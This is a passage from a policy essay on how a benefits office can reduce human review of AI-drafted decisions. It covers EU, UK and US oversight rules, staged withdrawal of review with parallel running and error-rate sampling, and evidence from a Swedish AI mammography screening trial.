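| Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use when the duties started | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A company that buys an existing type of system may never have to comply, because the duties apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly. A public authority must comply eventually. If the benefits office installs its system in November 2027 and the design stays the same, it will have until August 2030. By then it may have employed no reviewers for more than two years, and some of those who left will have forgotten the rules.

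The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support this understanding but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Britain's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026), and Article 22 still covers decisions made before then.

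Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most decisions. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), the new approach permits automated decisions with safeguards unless they involve special category data, sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

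A British benefits office could therefore stop reviewing most letters before it sends them, provided no other law forbids it. It would still need people to answer claimants. If 5% of a day's 300 claimants asked for a person to look again at their case, and each took an hour, the office would need about two full-time staff for this instead of ten reviewers.

Claimants would lose some protection, because human intervention would come only after the letter, and only if they ask for it. Suppose the AI system gets 15 of the 300 decisions a day wrong, and 40% of the people affected respond, the proportion who made contact in Robodebt's pilots. Even if the office corrects every error they raise, nine wrong decisions a day would stand. If reviewers first caught their usual nine errors, and 40% of the remaining six claimants responded, fewer than four would stand.

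Claims that include medical evidence are harder to automate. The office would need either the claimant's explicit consent for all the data behind the decision, or both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. It would also have to separate these claims from the rest, which may be difficult if people mention an illness in a box meant for something else.

The stricter rules and the safeguards apply only if a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". When judging this, organisations must consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, meaning automated assessment of a person's characteristics, but the Act leaves much else undefined. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful, which could include whether a five-minute approval is enough.

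### Waivers and minimum practices in Washington

The US rules considered here bind only federal agencies. They come from memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memorandum. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) describes both memoranda as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that agencies can follow.

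Much of M-25-21 reads like a case for removing old oversight. It tells agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and remove unnecessary requirements that inhibit innovation (AGORA's copy, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed the slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

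The same memorandum requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that this includes deciding claims for important federal benefits. Agencies must:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely impact, including its costs and how it compares with the existing process
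- monitor it, with periodic human review where feasible
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must comment on the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. This process approves the whole system, so it is closer to the institutional oversight that Green wants than to a reviewer's approval of one letter. But the independent reviewer works for the same agency, and no council or legislature votes on the result.

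M-25-21 also covers some systems that the EU's rule leaves out. An office can avoid Article 22 by showing that a person is meaningfully involved, whereas a federal agency's system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But the memorandum excludes software that follows only rules written by people. It probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt, which averaged incomes by a fixed formula, while Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind.

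Agencies can avoid the minimum practices in several ways. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though people should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with 150,000 claims waiting might well argue that human review is such an impediment. The officer must give written reasons for the waiver, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must normally publish a summary.

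Agencies can also decide that a system is not high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 presumes that AI used for hiring is high-impact, but only if its output is a principal basis for the decision. The benefits office could similarly claim that its system only drafts letters and that reviewers decide, but that claim would be hard to believe if the reviewers changed one draft in 500.

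### What the office must replace

| Where the benefits office is | May it stop reviewing each letter? | What must it provide? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Only if a law authorises automated decisions | The safeguards in that law and, once the AI Act's duties apply, trained overseers who can override and halt the system |
| UK | Yes for most claims, with stricter conditions for those that contain sensitive data | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
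| US federal government | Possibly, if its other oversight suits the risk | The seven minimum practices, unless the agency obtains a waiver |
| US state or city government | M-25-21 does not apply, so the answer depends on other law | Whatever that law requires, including due process |

These rules mostly protect functions such as intervention, explanation and appeal. They let the organisation decide who performs them. M-25-21 expressly lets an agency extend or adapt an existing appeal process to cover AI, but does not require it to keep the old one. Regulators occasionally require particular posts, as the FTC did in its settlement with Meta.

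Other laws also apply. If housing law gives every claimant a hearing before a tribunal, the office cannot replace the tribunal with a chatbot, even if the AI rule doesn't mention hearings. But it can drop the second landlord's letter if only its own manual requires it. A manager planning a redesign should trace each step to its legal source before deciding it is compulsory.

Complying with the law would also leave some of the reviewers' six jobs undone. Monitoring duties might cover looking for patterns across cases, but none of these rules clearly requires an office to train people who could decide claims by hand. M-25-21 requires a plan to discontinue a high-impact system that performs badly, but the plan will not help claimants much if the office has no other way to decide claims.

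### Whether the duties produce real review

Green thinks oversight mandates give false reassurance because reviewers cannot do what lawmakers expect of them. Some lawyers have similar doubts about the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty concerning automation bias will be hard to enforce. It requires suppliers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but a system's design and the conditions of its use can also cause the bias. For example, a supplier that puts a warning on the benefits office's screens still cannot make the director allow 16 minutes a file.

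Organisations may not check whether their reviewers are effective. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume this satisfies Article 26. But the chart would look the same for two offices whose reviewers had identical training and the same power to override the system, even if reviewers caught 60% of errors in one office and 10% in the other.

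People who value these duties can answer that the wording requires more than a chart. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", and Article 26 requires authority and support. A regulator could read these words as requiring evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Planting errors in a batch of files would be a relatively cheap way to run such an experiment.

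M-25-21 required agencies to have the minimum practices in place for a high-impact system by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. What happened at the deadline gives each side some support. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what several agencies did.

| Agency | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or returned them to an earlier stage |
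| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses |

The deadline seems to have made some agencies withdraw systems or at least reconsider them. But these are the agencies' own accounts, and a completed entry about human oversight does not show that anyone catches errors. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 reported uses of AI across the government and finds that agencies differ widely in how many they call high-impact. An agency that classifies few systems as high-impact will find it easier to comply.

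None of the current texts expressly requires an organisation to measure its reviewers' detection rate, so the sceptics seem right about them. But this gap is a reason to strengthen the duties rather than abolish them. A claimant with a right to human intervention can at least make someone open the file, and a lawyer can ask how long the reviewer spent on it.

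## How review can be changed in stages

Where the law allows, the benefits office can change one part of its review, watch what happens and then decide about the next, rather than either keeping all ten reviewers as they are or dismissing them. The best evidence that this can work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where a trial used one human reader instead of two for most scans.

### Four ways that rules change

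*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2012) uses the British House of Lords to show how far small changes can go. The Labour Party wanted to abolish the chamber but never did. A Liberal government limited the Lords' powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one later removed most of the hereditary members. The chamber gradually changed from an undemocratic assembly of aristocrats into a defender of civil liberties.

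They divide gradual change into four types, each of which could happen to a review.

| Type | How the rules change | How it could happen in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | An automated check takes over, and the office abolishes the reviewers' approval |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones | An automated check screens each draft before a reviewer reads it |
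| Conversion | People apply the same rules in a new way | The manual still says a reviewer must "examine" each claim, but the director decides that reading the software's summary is enough |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while circumstances change | Drafts rise from 300 to 900 a day, and nobody adjusts the reviewers' duties |

Conversion and drift are especially risky for oversight because they leave the written rules unchanged. An auditor who compares this year's manual with last year's will find no difference, even if reviewers now skim every file.

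Mahoney and Thelen expect the type of change to depend on whether defenders of the old rules can block reform and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing those rules. When people have little freedom, reformers can replace the rules if the defenders are weak, but tend to add a layer of new rules if the defenders are strong. When people have a lot of freedom, the rules are likely to be converted to new purposes if the defenders are weak, and to drift if the defenders are strong.

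A benefits office with a detailed manual and a powerful compliance department would therefore probably keep its reviewers, add automated checks and pay for both. The theory comes from the study of parliaments, pensions and governments, so it is only a rough guide to an office. But it gives a manager good reason to agree on how a new layer of checks will end before adding it.

### Small steps and strangler figs

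The political scientist Lindblom (1959) made the classic defence of small steps in *The science of "muddling" through*. He imagines an official in charge of inflation policy, who might try to list every relevant value in order of importance and rate every possible policy against the list. Lindblom thought this could work only for very simple problems. For complicated ones, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* likens this to looking at two nearby branches instead of the whole tree.

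On this account, people also work out what they want while comparing real options. The director of the benefits office may not know how many wrong refusals to accept in exchange for faster letters until a trial shows the actual trade-off.

Texas Politics acknowledges that small steps can be frustratingly slow. They can also lead to a slightly better version of the wrong process. Ford would probably never have abolished invoices by cutting a few clerks' jobs each year, which is why Hammer rejected caution.

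In *Strangler Fig*, the programmer Martin Fowler (2024) describes a gradual way to replace an entire software system. Programmers build new software around the old system and move its work across one piece at a time. Fowler named the method after vines that sprout in a tree, grow down to the soil and up to the light, and may eventually outlive the tree.

He has seen most attempts to replace a large system at once fail. They take too long for users who need new features, and programmers struggle to find out everything the old system does. Copying it faithfully also wastes effort, because much of what it does is unwanted. This supports both sides of the argument about keeping existing oversight, because the reviewers do useful work that nobody has written down but also demand a second landlord's letter for no known reason.

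Programmers dividing a system look for what Fowler calls seams, places where they can separate one part from the rest. He warns that old systems rarely have clean seams. In the benefits office, the obvious seam is the type of claim, because a renewal for someone with a steady, verified wage has little in common with a first claim from a lodger.

But the reviewers' jobs may not divide up the same way. If reviewers stop reading renewals, they won't notice that three renewals contain receipts in the same handwriting. The office should therefore start with its list of the reviewers' six jobs and record who will do each one at every stage, and how anyone would find out if it wasn't being done.

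### Running both processes on the same claims

Once it has that list, the office can begin parallel running. Microsoft's *Strangler Fig*, a guide for programmers, describes how to do this with databases. The new system writes every change to both the old and new databases, but keeps reading from the old one to check that they agree. The organisation retires the old database only after validating the new one.

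In the benefits office, caseworkers and reviewers would keep deciding every claim. The AI system would also draft a decision on each claim, but nobody would send it. The reviewers should not see these drafts before they decide, because if they copy the drafts, the office cannot fairly compare their decisions with the system's.

When the two decisions differ, someone has to work out which is wrong. An experienced official could read both without knowing which came from the software. The official should also check some claims on which the two agree, because the caseworker and the software may have made the same mistake, as the staff and the computer did in Michigan.

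Suppose the decisions differ on 8% of the day's 300 claims, and each check takes half an hour. Checking those 24 claims and one in ten of the others would take about 26 hours of reviewers' time a day. The office pays its reviewers $25 an hour, so this would cost about $650 a day.

### How many clean cases are enough

The office needs to define a serious error in advance, perhaps as one that wrongly stops a claimant's support or cuts it by more than $50 a week. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

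Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates this maximum is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean cases, the office can be 95% confident that serious errors affect fewer than about one claim in 1,000.

| Highest rate of serious errors the office will accept | Clean cases needed | Working days, all claims (300 a day) | Working days, refusals only (60 a day) |
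|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

Two weeks of parallel running therefore supports a much weaker claim about refusals than about all decisions together. Only 600 of those 3,000 cases would be refusals, so serious errors could still affect one refusal in 200. If the office plans to treat groups of decisions differently, it has to count each group separately.

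If a single serious error occurs, the upper bound rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the office would need roughly 4,700 cases to make the same claim, or 16 working days instead of ten. Extending the trial is fair only if the office plans for it before the trial starts, because a manager who keeps extending it until the numbers look good will eventually get that result even from a bad system.

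Good systems will often fail the test too. If the true rate of serious errors is one in 3,000, a third of what the office allows, there is still only a 37% chance of 3,000 cases without one. A single error only means that the office needs more cases, but an impatient manager may take it as proof that the software is unsafe.

The bound also depends on future claims resembling the ones in the trial. If the office tests the software in May and the ministry changes the form in June, the clean cases are little evidence of how the software will handle the new form. The same problem arises if the supplier updates the software. The rule also counts only errors that someone found. If nobody can spot a forged court order, three could go unnoticed among 60,000 cases that appear clean.

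### Where to withdraw review first

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies classify each use of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and how easily they could reverse an error. The formula for the value of reviewing one case supports a similar approach, since review is worth least where errors do little harm. The office should begin withdrawing review in those cases.

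Suppose 150 of the day's 300 claims are small awards (such as renewals that change a payment by a few dollars), 90 are larger awards and 60 are refusals. The office can start running all three groups in parallel on the same day. The small awards would reach 3,000 cases first.

| Group | Evidence the office requires | Earliest date, if there are no serious errors | Review after that |
|---|---|---|---|
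| Small awards | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Day 20 | One in ten |
| Larger awards | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Day 34 | One in ten |
| Refusals | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Day 500 | Every one until then |

The requirement is stricter for refusals because errors there can do more harm. The office refuses 15,000 claims a year, so a serious error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 15 families wrongly losing support each year, some of whom might lose their homes. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 would take two years without a serious error. Parallel running can therefore justify withdrawing review from small awards within a month, but for refusals it would take too long to help a manager who wants to deploy quickly.

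Even so, the first stage saves 36 hours of reading a day. Reading all 150 small awards at 16 minutes each takes 40 hours, and reading one in ten takes four. The office could give the saved time, the work of four and a half reviewers, to appeals or to the claims that have waited longest.

### Checks that end and checks that come back

Once all awards have moved to sampling, reviewers read a random 24 a day, or 120 in a five-day week. The office then needs a rule for when to restore full review. Xavier proposes that public bodies write "if-then" triggers in advance, so that a particular pattern of incidents automatically leads to stricter human oversight or a suspension.

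Suppose the software normally makes an error, usually a small one, in 5% of awards. In an ordinary week the reviewers would find about six errors in their 120 files. The office could restore full review whenever they find 12 or more.

| True share of awards with an error | Chance that the trigger goes off in a given week |
|---|---|
| 5% (normal) | 2% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 15% | 96% |

At this setting the office would have about one false alarm a year and would almost certainly notice within a week if errors tripled. It might take two or three weeks to notice that they had doubled. Errors in unread awards also go through while the office gathers evidence. If errors triple, 162 of the week's 1,080 unread awards will be wrong, compared with 54 normally. That may be tolerable for awards that the office can correct in the next payment, and is another reason not to start with refusals.

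A weekly count will miss rare but serious mistakes, so the office needs other triggers. It could pause a whole group of claims after one wrongly stopped payment, or after a jump in successful appeals. Without agreed triggers, managers have to argue during a crisis about whether to restore a check. Amazon's retail division reportedly brought in a senior sign-off only after its website failed, though the company denies adding one.

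Each remaining check also needs an end point, either a date or a result. For instance, the office could cut its sample from one in 10 to one in 20 after a year in which the trigger never went off. Xavier suggests reviewing such arrangements, along with any near misses and changes to the model, every three or six months. His framework draws on other people's reports and research, and he says he has not tested it.

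### People to fall back on

A trigger works only if somebody is available to act on it. Reading the 216 awards a day that the sample leaves out would take 57.6 hours, which is more than seven reviewers' work. If the office dismissed seven reviewers when it moved to sampling, it could not follow its own rule. It would do better to have them handle appeals and study errors, and to keep them trained to return to ordinary review within a day.

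Keeping enough reviewers to cover a complete failure of the AI system is harder, because they would have to decide claims from scratch. Suppose the office still has four reviewers who can do this, and each claim takes an hour. They could decide 32 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by 268 a day, or 1,340 a week. They could cover the 10% of claimants who face eviction if the office had already worked out how to identify them.

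Reviewers will lose the skill of deciding claims without the software unless they use it. Each of the four could decide five claims a week this way, which would take five hours and also give the office a small, ongoing comparison with the AI system's decisions. The office could also switch the system off for a day each year to find out what else it has lost, such as the paper forms or the password to an old database. New reviewers should take part, or the office will lose the skill when the people who have it retire.

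### A trial that withdrew the second reader

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

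Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored below 10, and two read each scan that scored 10, about 7% of the group's scans. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to finish reading the scan before they displayed the areas the software had marked as possible cancer.

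| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They still used their own judgement when the software rated a scan as high risk. Hernström and colleagues told them to call back women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists called back only 39% of these women.

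Finding more cancers does not by itself show that a screening programme has become safer, because some of those cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

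The rates in the table amount to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The researchers had decided in advance that the new process would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. They estimated a 12% reduction, with uncertainty ranging from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The process passed narrowly, but Gommers and colleagues did not show that it reduced interval cancers.

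The researchers needed about 100,000 women for this because comparing two low rates takes far more cases than showing that one rate stays under a fixed limit. They also had an earlier safety check, covering the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference could have been chance but gave no sign of a decline, and the review treats it the same way.

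The trial also used its fallback, standard reading, for the 342 scans that the software failed to analyse. This was easy because the same radiologists were still reading the control group's scans that way. A hospital that had used the new process for ten years might not have enough radiologists to do the same.

MASAI is strong evidence for withdrawing one of two readers under similar conditions. It does not show that the remaining reader can be withdrawn too, since a radiologist looked at every scan. The trial also added AI support and reduced the number of readings at the same time, so the results don't show how a single reader would have done without AI. It used one AI product and one make of scanner, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening scans.

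According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists in Denmark found more cancers with a third less reading, and a German study of 463,094 women also found more cancers when radiologists used AI. But these programmes arranged the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across MASAI and two other prospective trials, but advises against using it because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

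The benefits office would find it harder to detect errors than the Swedish researchers did. A cancer that screening misses is usually found eventually, and Sweden records it in a registry, but nobody keeps a registry of families who were entitled to support and gave up after a wrong refusal. To get comparable evidence, the office would have to reopen a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and contact the claimants.

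### Approval at every stage

Public bodies that treat oversight as a series of permissions can find it difficult to change review in stages. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German agencies about how they supervise digital projects. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility often have the power to veto a project. Project teams consult these units when a project changes, for example when it uses a new type of data or moves from prototype to wider use. Supervision mostly stops once the units approve.

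Under that arrangement, every stage of the benefits office's plan could need new permission. If three units each took four weeks, one after another, the office would wait 36 weeks in total for three stages. It might be tempted to skip the stages and ask once for permission to remove the review altogether. It could instead ask the units to approve the whole plan at the start, including its evidence requirements and triggers, and consult them again only to change those.

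The German officials also said that project teams and compliance units had an adversarial relationship. Some admitted to censoring themselves or reducing a project's scope before consulting the units. In the benefits office, a team that expected conflict might leave an awkward comparison out of its report, which would defeat the purpose of parallel running. Schmitz and colleagues heard that projects went better when compliance staff joined the steering team.

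Staff may also have no time for the extra work. The officials said that employees outside digital units had heavy workloads and saw tasks such as developing evaluation measures as a burden. The benefits office's 26 hours of daily comparisons would fall on its most experienced staff, whom it also needs for difficult claims. The interviews with officials show that a sound plan can fail because nobody has the authority or time to carry it out. They do not establish how common these problems are, because there were only six and all the interviewees had taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated.

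Fowler makes a similar point about companies. He expects the new system to end up in the same mess as the old one if the organisation and its leaders do not change.

### The price of running two processes

Critics of parallel running object that an organisation pays for both processes but benefits from only one. For the small awards, the comparisons would cost $13,000 over 20 days, even if the office charged the whole $650 a day to that group. Waiting would also delay freeing four and a half reviewers' time, worth $900 a day, or $18,000 over the same period. The office would recover this $31,000 in about seven weeks. It would also have to keep its caseworkers for longer, which could cost more than the reviewers' time and the comparisons combined if the software replaces many of them.

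Delay also harms claimants. If the software could draft 900 decisions a day but the old process can issue only 300, running both in parallel for four weeks adds 12,000 claims to the queue. The office can shorten the trial by first running the software on 3,000 claims already decided by the old process. If the software's decision differs on 8% of them, checking those 240 claims would take 120 hours and cost $3,000.

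Old claims are weaker evidence than new ones because some of the old decisions were wrong and the forms may have changed since. The supplier may also have used the same files to configure the software, which would make the software look more accurate than it is. Old claims are best used to reject a bad system quickly, so that the office spends weeks on live claims only with a better one.

Fowler reports that people often resist building temporary software that lets the old and new systems work together, because they know they will throw it away. He thinks the lower risk and earlier benefits outweigh the cost. That seems right when a mistake would be expensive and hard to reverse. For a task like taking the minutes of a staff meeting, running the old and new systems in parallel would waste time.

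### Reviewers who know they are spare

Another objection is that reviewers may make less effort during parallel running and sampling, either because software is checking too, as Ting's criticism of redundancy suggests, or because their jobs will end next year. Their poorer results would then make the software look better by comparison.

The office could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. Each week it could put one wrong draft, based on a real mistake from a past appeal, into each of the ten reviewers' files, and have the software block the letter if the reviewer misses the error. After six weeks it would have 60 results. If the reviewers caught 36, their detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be 21 points, too wide for the result to be of much use.

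Reviewers should know that the office plants errors, but not where. The office should also count how often reviewers overturn correct drafts, because expecting planted errors may lead them to see errors that aren't there. It should use the results to judge the process, not to discipline someone who misses one file, or reviewers will try to work out among themselves which claims are fake.

An organisation may even intend its reviewers to relax a little. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores partly to make them less likely to call back women with low-risk scans and more alert to cancer in high-risk ones. This is sensible if the scores are good. But if the software gave a dangerous scan a low score, the only radiologist to read it would already have a reason to relax. The office should therefore put some of its planted errors among the claims that its own software rates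 as safe.

### Temporary checks that stay

Temporary layers of review can easily become permanent. The House of Lords survived for more than a century after the founding of a party that wanted to abolish it, partly because each reform made it easier to accept. In the benefits office, someone would remember a good reason for each temporary check, but five checks that each add two minutes to each of 300 daily files would take 50 hours a day, the work of more than six reviewers.

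If a check has an end date, those who want to keep it have to justify it. Without an end date, the compliance department can keep the check by refusing to approve its removal. If the check expires on 30 June, the department has to persuade an independent office to renew it, and that office can require evidence, such as errors that no other check caught.

Duplicate checks on small awards can expire automatically, but the only human check on refusals should not, because a busy director could let it lapse by forgetting the date. When that date arrives, someone should have to decide whether to keep the check, and it should stay in place until they do.

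Temporary removals of review can also become permanent. The plan may say that full review will return if errors rise, but after a year the reviewers may have found other jobs and the director may have spent the money for their salaries on something else. The office can reduce this risk by keeping the reviewers' posts in the budget until the trial period ends, and by practising the return to full review at least once while the reviewers are still there.
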